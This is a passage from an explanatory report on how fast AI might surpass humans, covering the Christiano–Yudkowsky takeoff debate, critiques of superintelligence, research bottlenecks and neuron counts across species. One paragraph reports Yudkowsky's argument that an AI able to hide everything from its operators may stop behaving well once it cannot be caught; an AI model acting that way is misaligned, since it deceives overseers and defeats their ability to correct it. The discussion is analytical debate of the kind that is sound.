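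Christiano gives reasons why natural selection would miss simple ways to improve skills such as passing on knowledge. Selection does not favor a skill because it will help distant descendants. It also acts on individuals, who barely benefit from passing knowledge to the next generation, even though the group may benefit greatly. When a species or its surroundings change, a skill that was nearly worthless can quickly become valuable. Christiano thinks the same pattern holds for technology. Features that engineers are trying to improve, such as the usefulness of AI, tend to improve steadily, while features they ignore can change abruptly.

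He also argues that the human jump is strong evidence that intelligence is prone to jumps only if we would not otherwise have expected one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 25 percent chance that natural selection would neglect culture and produce a jump even if intelligence had no such tendency. If intelligence does have the tendency, the chance of a jump is at most 100 percent, so seeing one can multiply the odds in favour of the tendency by at most four. Someone who first thought the tendency 20 percent likely could end no higher than 50 percent.

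In a 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that theories that explain away an awkward case often have a low prior probability. If the neglect of culture had only a 1 percent chance of producing a jump, the same calculation would allow the odds to rise a hundredfold. But this neglect does not look especially contrived, since chimpanzees had no obvious use for physics.

### Whether developers would overlook the same things

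The AI researcher Richard Ngo examines Christiano's argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He thinks chimpanzees have fairly good general cognitive skills, such as memory and abstraction, and fairly good social skills. They seriously lack cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. Parrots can form words, yet even they have no primitive language of their own. He considers three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture, and gives a very rough probability that each is the most important:

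| Explanation | Probability | What it suggests about progress |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural skills are of little use until other skills are near the human level | 40% | Their value can rise suddenly |
| Selection did not directly favour cultural skills | 45% | Developers who pursue such skills could avoid a jump |
| Cultural skills are too complex to acquire until other skills are near the human level | 15% | They can arrive quickly once the other skills are in place |

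The 45 percent explanation fits Christiano's argument best. Selection on individuals could easily miss the benefits of language, because language is useless without both a speaker and a listener, and speakers may lie or listeners may fail to return the favour. But Ngo notes that many altruistic behaviours have overcome similar obstacles, for example by starting among relatives. If cultural skills are worth little until other skills improve, even a breeder who wanted chimpanzees with culture would have seen little benefit at first.

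Ngo also doubts that developers will promptly adopt every simple and powerful improvement, and gives this a 30 percent chance. AI researchers dismissed the potential of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of early networks. Ngo suspects that nobody would have predicted the benefits of cultural learning in apes without having seen an example. If an idea works better with more computing power, finding it ten years late could produce a larger jump than finding it on time, because computing power would have grown in the meantime.

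Ngo estimated a 50 percent chance that simple changes were available to chimpanzees. One commenter multiplied this by Ngo's 30 percent estimate for a second claim. If Christiano needs both claims to be true and they are independent, the chance that both are true is 15 percent, so his argument is 85 percent likely to fail. Ngo revised his view much less than that, because he thinks a reply to a reply leaves little scope for changing one's mind about the original claim. Another commenter argued that Christiano does not need developers to be better than natural selection at finding improvements, because even clumsy developers would make gradual progress in usefulness if they kept choosing the more useful system.

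An incomplete AI can also be useful because people can do the parts of a job that it cannot, whereas a wild animal has to do everything for itself. Ngo sees this as a natural reason to expect AI's economic usefulness to grow fairly continuously, even if developers overlook something important. Overall, he finds Christiano's argument plausible but "far from fully convincing".

### The 2021 debate

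*MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* records a Discord debate about AI takeoff between Yudkowsky and Christiano on 14 September 2021. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano had explained why machines might differ from apes but had not shown why machine progress would be smooth. He said chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's technology but less than 10 percent of the human impact. Similarly, he could think of no earlier company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. The 95 percent is his rough figure, and it is no easier to measure than a percentage of intelligence.

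Yudkowsky's better argument rests on how natural selection works. It adds only a few genes at a time, and it favoured hominids who could chip hand-axes and outwit one another. Their descendants built nuclear plants with much the same brains. He infers that some small changes to a mind improve it in very many fields at once. Christiano's account of neglect leaves this possibility open, because it concerns how natural selection came upon such a change and whether developers would reach one by smaller steps.

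Yudkowsky conceded that the curve should look at least somewhat different when developers aim for general ability. GPT-3, a language model, and MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, had already reached broad but shallow generality in a way that animals had not. He also found it plausible that a machine will become general while still simpler than a chimpanzee. But developers could then give it a hundred times more computing power, and he saw no reason why the result should take years to matter.

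He also argued that gradual gains in ability can have sudden effects. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it does from its operators has a reason to behave well, because they would probably catch it misbehaving, but one that can hide everything may act quite differently. This threshold depends on the operators as much as on the AI, so people might not be able to predict it from steadily rising test scores.

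Christiano expected people to build weak and nearly useless versions of each kind of AI, such as coding assistants, before slightly better ones. He expected AI to eventually contribute as much to AI research as people do, and to drive most of the progress from then on. He compared this to the moment when cultural change became as fast as biological evolution and overtook it. Yudkowsky asked exactly when in hominid history that happened.

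The question of when the crossing happened is awkward for both Yudkowsky and Christiano. If nobody can date it even in hindsight, people living through another one may miss it. But a change that nobody can date may also have been less abrupt than Yudkowsky's account suggests. Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could measure real progress in AI. Christiano suggested measuring how fast the computing power needed for a given task falls, or how fast output quality rises at constant spending.

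Christiano thought a sudden takeoff was very likely in one scenario, where people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

### Learning that died with each generation

Quintin Pope's essay *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* gives a more specific account of what natural selection left unused. A "sharp left turn" is a nickname for a sudden burst of general ability in an AI. Pope starts by noting that brains learn much faster than species evolve. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.26 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection completes one round. In most species, he says, death then wipes out everything the brain has learned.

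Human culture preserves a little of what each generation learns. If only one ten-thousandth survives, each generation still passes on about 126,000 updates' worth of learning. Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. He assumes that one update in a brain achieves at least as much as one generation of selection, which he thinks likely but does not measure. On his account, brains had been improving smoothly, and culture suddenly began to pass on learning that had previously been lost.

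He sees no comparable waste in AI training. Developers put most of their computing power into one large model and keep the result, rather than training millions of tiny models, deleting them all and then slightly adjusting the design. They train each new model from scratch, but each uses much more computing power than the one before. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used about 11 percent as much as the newest. Recovering everything they had learned would therefore add little.

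Pope concludes that human evolution should play no part in forecasts of how fast AI will improve. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it fitted landmines as hubcaps, and says other car makers can learn almost nothing from its accidents. He still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, because AI systems could speed up AI research or gather new training data for themselves. But he expects either process to be less abrupt than the human jump, since neither would suddenly make learning many times faster. He also expects AI systems to need data from each new field before they become good at it.

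One commenter objected to his account of other animals, pointing out that some birds teach their young to find food and avoid predators, and that primates learn from one another, so death does not erase everything a generation has learned. If passing on knowledge were enough to make a species so powerful, other species should have built civilisations too. Another commenter suggested that what matters is whether each generation passes on more than the last. This would still set humans apart from other animals, but it does not explain why human knowledge began to grow when theirs did not. If the cause was a small improvement in the brain, the comparison with AI is relevant again.

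Another commenter said that the language models of the time could not keep improving on their own. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, by contrast, would come out knowing more mathematics, and AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, became superhuman within days. The commenter thought a sudden takeoff might follow once someone got language models to improve in this way. Another replied that they saw no particular reason to expect a large leap from this. Developers already had many ideas for self-directed learning but had not worked hard on them, because ordinary training data was cheaper.

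The example of the mathematicians suggests a possible gap in Pope's argument. A language model may work out something new during a task and lose it afterwards, unless someone saves it in notes or uses it in later training. Over millions of tasks, models could lose a lot of learning this way, much as each generation of apes did. The loss matters only if models discover much that was not already in their training data. Developers also have a commercial reason to recover useful discoveries, and they could do so a little at a time.

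Yudkowsky has since come closer to Pope on one point, accepting with Soares that language and science may not be thresholds for AI.

### Whether training would cross a threshold gradually

Vinding and Yudkowsky disagree about whether any thresholds as important as language remain. Christiano could agree with Yudkowsky that some do and still expect no jump, because developers who reward every bit of progress would cross a threshold in small steps.

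Ngo isolates this second disagreement with a thought experiment in which a breeder always selects the monkeys that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation, until the monkeys build one. Ngo thinks Christiano would expect their progress to be much more continuous than that of our own ancestors. Ngo leans slightly towards expecting a jump like the one our ancestors made, because culture may be of little use until an animal is close to the human level in other ways.

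For a machine slightly smarter than people, this matters only if a threshold lies just above us, and nobody in the debate offers a way to locate one in advance. If developers pass the human level in small steps, machines just below it will already do much of what machines just above it can do, so people will have some experience to judge by. That experience might not stay useful for long. Christiano suggested that once AI had doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three.

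## The case that extra intelligence brings less than it seems

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how machines will pass the human level, but both expect them to pass it and to do a great deal afterwards. Some critics deny that such a level exists. Others accept that it does, but think a machine just above it would gain little from its advantage, or could understand nothing that people could not.

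### No single ladder

The writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He names eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus and a blue whale, and points out that science has no way to rank them by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person, though it is dim in other ways. Machines are already just as uneven. A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else. Kelly expects future machines to be "extra-human", outside our experience but not necessarily above us.

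He supports this by arguing that bacteria are as highly evolved as people, because every living species comes from an unbroken line of about three billion years of successful reproduction. That is true of ancestry, but it does not make species equal in anything else, just as it does not make tortoises as fast as cheetahs.

Kelly's argument about trade-offs is better. Machines can outrun people, lift more and cut more precisely, yet 200 years after the Industrial Revolution no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Engineers cannot maximise every quality of a design at once, so Kelly expects a mind that does a bit of everything to lose to specialists. These trade-offs matter most when resources are fixed, but a new phone can have a faster processor, a better camera and more storage than an old one because its designers had better parts. A general machine could also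 lose to a specialised machine at every task and still beat people at all of them.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses do not go together in the way we are used to. Their example is image classifiers, programs that label pictures, which can give a picture an absurd label after a change too small for people to see. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to features that people cannot see, although critics had taken such mistakes as proof that the programs understand nothing. Nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence because they fall for optical illusions. By the same reasoning, a high IQ score is weak evidence of a machine's other abilities, even if IQ goes along with other abilities in people.

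The philosopher Susan Schneider expects capable AI systems to be superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others, without first passing through a stage of being humanlike overall. If so, we may never see a humanlike machine that warns us a superhuman one is coming. A machine near our level is likely to be uneven because it would have to beat people at many skills at once to be better overall. If it has a 95 percent chance of beating people at each of 50 unrelated skills, it has only about an 8 percent chance of beating them at all 50. With a 99.9 percent chance at each skill, that rises to about 95 percent. Real skills overlap, which makes beating people at all 50 more likely in both cases.

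Yudkowsky and Soares answer that we can compare minds without a scale. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that we can forecast the impact of AI without saying how intelligent ChatGPT, a human and a fruit fly each are. They argue it is enough to know that AI systems keep improving at a widening range of skills and will eventually surpass people at some of immense practical importance.

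Yudkowsky had given a more exact version years earlier, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, had written an essay against the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond people. He denied that general intelligence exists, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers the theorem trivial and its use here a bad sign. Most possible problems have no pattern, unlike the real world, which has many.

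Yudkowsky illustrates this with programs that predict coin flips. One always gives heads a probability of 73 percent, which is perfect for a coin that lands heads 73 percent of the time and poor for most others. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability of

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about two thirds. After a couple of hundred flips, this program does almost as well as the first on the coin that suits the first best, and it can also learn a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time. But if the sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, it learns only that a third of the flips are heads, while a person notices the pattern and predicts every flip. Each of these predictors copes with more kinds of pattern than the one before and loses little elsewhere, so we can rank them without scoring them.

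This answers Kelly when one mind is better at nearly everything. It is a weaker answer for a machine slightly smarter than people, which will probably be better at some things and worse at others. If Kelly and his allies are right, nobody can predict what such a machine could do by extrapolating from chimpanzees and humans, but that doesn't show it must be weak. A system with superhuman skill at software and chemistry, and a child's grasp of everything else, could change the world more than one that was slightly better than people at everything. Kelly himself expects new kinds of mind to solve problems that people cannot.

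### Limits outside the mind

In his other argument, Chollet accepts that minds can improve but doubts that this will achieve much. He writes that tuning a brain won't expand intelligence, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt won't raise its output. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges, so most of their potential went unused. He thinks our surroundings still limit us more than our brains do. If one part of a system starts improving itself, he expects the other parts to become bottlenecks.

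Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Reading the literature and thinking hard cannot reveal how cells age, because nobody has done the necessary experiments yet, and those experiments have to wait for cells to age. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Computer simulations help, but they run faster than the real process only by leaving something out, so someone has to check them against it.

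A formula from computer engineering, known as Amdahl's law, gives the size of the effect. Suppose a project takes one year, and a better mind does a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast. That share now takes *s*/*k* of a year, and the rest still takes 1 − *s*. The whole project therefore speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

| Share of the work that speeds up | That share goes 1.1 times as fast | 10 times | 1,000 times | Upper limit |
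|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.05 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.09 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.10 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

If half of a project's time is spent waiting for cells to grow, even infinitely fast thinking cannot make the project more than twice as fast. Doing the thinking 10 percent faster speeds up the project by about *s* times 10 percent, where *s* is the share of the project's time spent thinking. The elasticity is therefore roughly *s*, which is never more than 1. The formula does not determine how much faster a slightly more intelligent mind would think through a problem. Someone who expects large returns can still argue that a small gain in intelligence makes the thinking many times faster, for example by turning an unsolvable step into an easy one.

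Two recent papers derive limits of the same kind. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) treats experimental verification as the bottleneck and calculates a bound on how far intelligence can speed up progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) asks how much research would get done with unlimited computing power if AI could do only a share α of the tasks and people had to do the rest. With a human workforce of size *L*, research capacity can never exceed

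*L* / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)).

Here σ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is close to zero, nothing can replace the human tasks, and if AI does half the tasks, output is limited to twice what people could produce alone, as in Amdahl's law. When σ is 0.5, the limit is four times what people could produce alone if AI does half the tasks, and a hundred times if it does 90 percent. A bottleneck always limits output in this model, but moderate substitution can raise the limit a great deal.

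The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor look for bottlenecks in society as well as in the laboratory. In their essay on AI as a "normal technology", quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they split the "slippery" idea of intelligence into capability and power. By power they mean the ability to change one's surroundings, which is close to what "capability" means in this report. An AI system may do better on every test of ability without gaining much power. In a later guide to the essay, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they add that many limits on an AI's power are outside the system, "and should be", so it cannot remove them by redesigning itself. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the harm the delay does and nobody is waiting for a cleverer idea about how to modernise it.

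In the slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan names three kinds of limit on human ability. Chess players are limited by computing ability, writers by the task itself, and medical researchers by a lack of knowledge. A machine that only calculates better has an obvious advantage at chess, but Narayanan thinks most tasks are not like chess. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that more computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as chess, coding and proving theorems, but that extra reasoning has diminishing returns in real-world domains.

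Narayanan and Kapoor use political forecasting as their test case. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, because good teams with simple software already get nearly everything they can out of the data. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that human evolution did not select for the best possible forecasting scores, so it would be odd if people had reached them. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that their claim was not about biology, because human forecasters have improved through training, polls and software, and will improve further with AI. This is a fair answer, but it makes the prediction hard to test, since a team that relies heavily on AI still counts as human.

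The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that intelligence alone does not bring power. Presidents are powerful because millions of people accept their authority, and physicists have no such authority. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, though having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, rather than one AI to outthink everyone. A reader replied that a single AI system could combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's social skills and run as thousands of cooperating copies, which would let it acquire authority too.

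Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet is that clever agents look for ways round bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the world economy did not run out of wheat in the year 1200. Some descendants of early apes took up farming, though someone watching those apes might have thought the forest's food supply would always limit how fast apes could multiply. He suggests that an AI able to design proteins to order could build its own biological machinery, and would then need little from the rest of the economy. Making and testing the proteins would still be a bottleneck, though perhaps a much less severe one.

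In terms of Amdahl's law, finding a way round a bottleneck shortens the part of the work that faster thinking was assumed to leave unchanged. Imagine a ten-year search for a drug, with five years of thinking and five one-year experiments that must run one after another. Instant thinking cuts the project to five years. If a better mind also chooses its experiments so well that it needs only two, the project takes two years, even though each experiment still takes a year. But if a regulator requires all five experiments, the project still takes five years unless the researcher persuades the regulator or gets round the law.

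Yudkowsky also imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times as fast but whose computers are ordinary. He guesses that AI progress might speed up by a factor of 50. Amdahl's law gives that result if thinking takes up about 98 percent of AI research. He also guesses that chips a thousand times as fast, with ordinary researchers, would speed up progress by at most a factor of five. A factor of five would require computing to take up 80 percent of the work, but the two shares would then total an impossible 178 percent. Both speedups are possible only if researchers can change how they work, and he does say that the fast thinkers would choose smaller experiments that finish sooner. His disagreement with Chollet is therefore largely about how easily thinking can replace other inputs, which σ measures.

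Yudkowsky's evidence that intelligence can make up for other limits is mixed. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go from scratch in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. But a Go program can play millions of practice games inside a computer, so it never has to wait for the outside world. He also cites the long exponential growth of the world economy against Chollet's claim that self-improving systems progress only linearly. The number of workers and the amount of machinery grew over the same period, so this growth shows that civilisations get round bottlenecks over centuries but gives little idea of how quickly a single clever mind would. Yudkowsky is more convincing when he says that needing some experience does not mean needing a lot. A machine that must practise before it can do a job may need three days or three decades, and we cannot tell which from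 Chollet's argument.

If outside limits are as common as Narayanan and Kapoor think, better thinking alone will not quickly transform work that depends on slow experiments, construction or other people's consent. Mathematics and much of software are different, because nearly all the work can happen inside a computer. Slow experiments also don't determine how far progress can eventually go. Even a twofold speedup, the limit in the first row of the table, would be an enormous change in medicine, because the advances of the next twenty years would arrive within ten. The bottlenecks people meet every day in AI-assisted work measure *s* more directly than any of these examples.

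### Whether people can already understand anything

In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch argues that no machine could understand something that people never could, even if it had unlimited time to think and never had to wait for the outside world. He calls people "universal explainers", by analogy with universal computers, which can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks that people can already create and understand any explanation a mind could have, and that another mind could outdo them only in speed and memory, which people can add to with machines of their own. A novel by the science-fiction writer Greg Egan includes a fictional version of this idea, called the "General Intelligence Theorem".

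Yudkowsky replies that a person can simulate a computation by hand without understanding it. Someone with a pencil, paper and the instructions for a chess program could work out its next move without knowing why the move is good, or even that the symbols stand for chess pieces. At one operation a second, without sleep, a person would also need about 32 years to do what a processor performing a billion operations a second does in one second.

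Deutsch's claim does not depend on people working through programs by hand, though. People usually come to understand a hard idea by building up simpler ones, and many teenagers now learn calculus, which nobody could have taught them before Newton and Leibniz invented it. Limited memory is also a weaker objection than it seems, because notes and diagrams let us work through a long argument piece by piece. But the comparison with computers cannot show that every explanation breaks down into pieces small enough for people to handle. Mathematicians could prove that computers are universal because they had defined exactly what a computation is, and nobody has defined understanding that precisely.

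Kelly, who doubts that superhuman intelligence means anything, gives another reason not to rely on universality. All computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited time and memory, which no real computer or brain has. A machine that thought just like a person, but a thousand times as fast, would do nearly three years of a person's thinking in one day. Even if Deutsch is right about what people can understand, such a machine would still win most contests against them.

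Even if universality holds, a machine's methods could still surprise people. Yudkowsky gives the example of showing an air conditioner's design to someone in 1517. They would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature. A teacher could explain the connection, probably in an afternoon. So if Deutsch is right, people could learn to understand a machine's methods, whereas chimpanzees cannot understand ours, but they might do so only after seeing the results.

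Kelly suggests that intelligence may have a maximum and that humans may already be at it or just below it. He reasons that intelligence is probably finite because every physical quantity we know of is, but this doesn't show that the limit is near us. Miles argues in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* that once a species has language and culture, natural selection stops rewarding higher intelligence, so no species anywhere will evolve to be much more intelligent than we are. Henrich's work on genes and culture evolving together suggests the opposite. Even if Miles is right, his argument would not rule out a smarter AI, because engineers do not rely on natural selection.

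*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) separates limits on intelligence itself from lower limits that a machine might reach first. Even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and even the best possible neural network may waste much of the computing power it runs on. Progress could also stall earlier because of flaws in the AI that began it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) nevertheless considers a plateau at or near the human level unlikely, especially for groups of AI systems that share what they learn. It expects the level AI reaches to depend on whether growth in computing power and better algorithms can outpace diminishing returns to research.

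## How far apart snakes, dogs, chimpanzees and humans are

Anyone who reasons from chimpanzees to machines relies on some idea of how large the gap between chimpanzees and humans is. Biologists have tried to measure it by counting the neurons, or nerve cells, in each species' brain and by giving apes and people the same problems. In neuron counts, the gap is smaller than the one between snakes and dogs or the one between dogs and chimpanzees. In behavioural tests, its size depends heavily on the problem.

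### The steps in neurons

Brain weight is a poor guide to what an animal can do. The capuchin monkey has a smaller brain than the capybara, a giant South American rodent (52 grams compared with 75), but behaves far more flexibly. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) attributes this to the number of neurons, which is 3.7 billion in the capuchin and 1.6 billion in the capybara. Rodent species with more neurons also have larger ones, so a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons weighs 35 times as much. Primate neurons stay about the same size across species, so a primate brain with ten times as many weighs only 11 times as much. A rodent brain with as many neurons as a human one would weigh about 35 kilograms.

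Herculano-Houzel's laboratory counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain intact. The researchers shake the liquid so that the nuclei spread evenly, count those in a few tiny samples and scale up to the whole volume. They then use a stain that marks only neurons to find what share of the nuclei came from neurons.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
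|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | varies by species | under 78 million | no mammalian cortex |
| Dog | 86 g | 2.25 billion | 0.53 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 400 g | about 27 billion (estimate) | about 7.4 billion |
| Human | 1,508 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |

The cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, has its own column because a review that Herculano-Houzel cites found that intelligence across species correlated most closely with the number of neurons there and how fast they carry signals.

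The dog figures come from two animals. Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017), in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, found about 625 million cortical neurons in a golden retriever and 429 million in a smaller mixed-breed dog. For the chimpanzee, Collins, Turner and colleagues (2016), in *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere*, measured 742 places in the cortex of one hemisphere and estimated that it had 3.7 billion neurons, which the table doubles to cover both hemispheres. The chimpanzee's whole-brain total is calculated from Herculano-Houzel's rule for primates, in which brain mass rises with the number of neurons to the power 1.056 and a 1,500-gram brain has 93 billion neurons.

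The neuron count for snakes is only an upper limit. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues, 2022) examined 18 species of snake along with many lizards and turtles. The highest count among the lizards and snakes was 78 million, in an Asian water monitor, which is slightly fewer than a golden hamster has. Snakes have no equivalent of the six-layered cortex of mammals, so the last column cannot include them. They also have unusually few neurons in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, partly because they have no legs. Some of the difference in neuron count between snakes and dogs therefore has little to do with intelligence.

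| Step | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake to dog | no single figure | more than 28 times | no comparison |
| Dog to chimpanzee | 4.6 times | 12 times | 14 times |
| Chimpanzee to human | 3.8 times | 3.2 times | 2.2 times |

The ratios are uncertain, but it is fairly safe to say that the ratio of cortical neurons between chimpanzees and dogs is larger than the one between humans and chimpanzees. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with average counts for the human cortex of 10.2 to 21 billion neurons. For chimpanzees, Herculano-Houzel gives six to seven billion in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016), while *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) cites an estimate of eight billion. Taking the extremes, humans have 1.3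 to 3.5 times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, which have 10 to 19 times as many as dogs.

So the smallest step in neurons goes with by far the largest difference in capability, as people who expect large returns from small gains would predict. But that step is small only compared with the others. Going from dog to chimpanzee takes almost four doublings of cortical neurons, and going from chimpanzee to human takes a little more than one. Few people would call a mind with twice as much of anything "slightly" smarter. If neuron count measured intelligence, a machine 10 percent more intelligent than humans would be only about an eighth as far above humans, in doublings, as humans are above chimpanzees.

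The human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, so neuron counts give no evidence that it is a new design. Herculano-Houzel's rule predicts 93 billion neurons, and the actual average is 86 billion. Kverková and colleagues found only four major upward shifts in how many neurons animals have for their size in over 300 million years: in birds, in mammals, in the group of birds that includes parrots and songbirds, and in primates. None separates humans from other apes, but the researchers reported only shifts in groups of more than three species, so they would have left out one unique to humans.

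### Steps of the same size that brought less

Herculano-Houzel notes that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and that gorillas should have about three times as many as baboons. Humans build nuclear reactors, but gorillas have no technological advantage over baboons on anything like that scale. Tripling the neurons brought a far larger gain in technology between gorillas and humans than between baboons and gorillas.

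Herculano-Houzel thinks mental ability may rise exponentially with the number of neurons because neurons work in combination, perhaps with a threshold once processing reaches some critical point. With 2.2 times as many neurons, there are nearly five times as many possible pairs. But a cortical neuron connects to thousands of others, not billions, so nearly all of those pairs never form. Her proposal is a reasonable guess about why the last tripling mattered more, but she offers no measurement of the effect.

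Extinct humans fill in part of the gap between apes and modern humans. According to *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013), a survey of research on apes and early humans, *Homo erectus* had a brain of about 1,000 cubic centimetres, at least twice the size of a living great ape's and three quarters the size of ours. By the primate rule, it would have held a little over 60 billion neurons. *Homo erectus* made symmetrical stone hand-axes, hunted large game and spread as far as Southeast Asia, adjusting to different climates. The hand-axe then stayed almost unchanged for over a million years, with hardly any sign of new abilities apart from the control of fire.

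Most of the growth from ape-sized to human-sized brains had therefore happened long before anything like modern capability appeared. One possible explanation is that adding the last quarter of the modern human brain's size crossed a threshold. Another is that *Homo erectus* had too little accumulated knowledge to build on. The archaeological record can't show which is right, because it preserves stone tools but not speech. But it does count against any simple rule in which capability rises steadily with brain size.

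### Why neuron counts may mislead

The African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found 97.5 percent of them in the cerebellum of the one elephant they examined, and suggested that they process signals from the trunk and from very low-pitched calls. The elephant's cortex has only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the human figure. Counting only cortical neurons puts humans back in first place, but this is a revised measure. Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed that intelligence went with the neurons of the cortex and cerebellum together, and by that count the elephant has three times as many as we do. There may be good reasons to leave out neurons that serve a trunk. Still, humans coming first is weaker evidence that a measure tracks intelligence if researchers adjusted the measure after seeing which animal came first.

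Ranking species by cortical neurons also groups unlikely animals together. The brown bear that Jardim-Messeder and colleagues studied had about 250 million cortical neurons, the same as a house cat, in a cortex more than nine times as heavy. But this was a single zoo animal, and its cortex was thin for its area, possibly because the tissue had wasted away. Raccoons have nearly as many cortical neurons as dogs in a brain the size of a cat's. Some parrots have 3.14 billion neurons in the corresponding part of the forebrain, according to The Scientist's *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons*. That is about six times the dog's cortical total. Parrots are clever, but ranking species by neurons puts them well above dogs and not far below chimpanzees.

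Larger animals also tend to have more neurons. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* finds that body mass accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in the number of telencephalon neurons among mammals, and about 90 percent among primates. The telencephalon is the part of the brain that includes the cortex. A neuron count therefore partly reflects the animal's size.

Cortical neuron counts are least convincing as a measure of intelligence when we compare members of the same species. The golden retriever had 46 percent more cortical neurons than the smaller dog, but nobody would expect it to be 46 percent more intelligent. The three studies in *The uniqueness of the human brain* all found that some people had at least twice as many cortical neurons as others. In one, the lowest count was 7.2 billion, slightly below the figure for the chimpanzee. Some of this spread must be measurement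 error, and the studies used different methods. But if a person can have a chimpanzee's number of cortical neurons and still live an ordinary human life, the number alone cannot explain the difference between the species. Herculano-Houzel warns against applying the cross-species pattern to individuals, whose brains differ for other reasons.

One of those reasons is wiring. According to Kverková and colleagues, processing capacity is also affected by the connections between neurons, the distances between them and the speed of their signals, none of which a cell count measures. *Neuropil distribution in the cerebral cortex differs between humans and chimpanzees* (Spocter, Hopkins and colleagues, 2012) found that the mesh of fibres and connections filling the space between cell bodies is arranged differently in the two species. Researchers also disagree about the size of the prefrontal cortex,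 which helps with planning. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats an old estimate that it makes up nearly 30 percent of the human neocortex and 17 percent of the chimpanzee's. But *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) found that it holds about 8 percent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. The region could take up more of the cortex in humans without holding a larger share of the neurons, and researchers also draw its borders in different places.

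If Yudkowsky is right that chimpanzee and human brains differ mostly in their algorithms, neuron counts don't measure most of the gap between the two species.

### Apes and children on the same tests

In the largest direct comparison, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Half of the set covered the physical world: remembering where a reward was, judging which of two amounts was larger, and choosing a tool that would work. The other half was social and included copying a solution, following a gaze and understanding what someone was trying to do.

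| | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged two and a half | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have special skills for learning from others, which appear early and let children absorb their culture's knowledge. If humans were simply cleverer all round, the children should have led on both halves of the test. The finding fits the view that culture accounts for most of the human jump in capability. It doesn't show that chimpanzees and humans are equal at physical reasoning, because the children were two years old and would later learn things that apes never do, such as long division.

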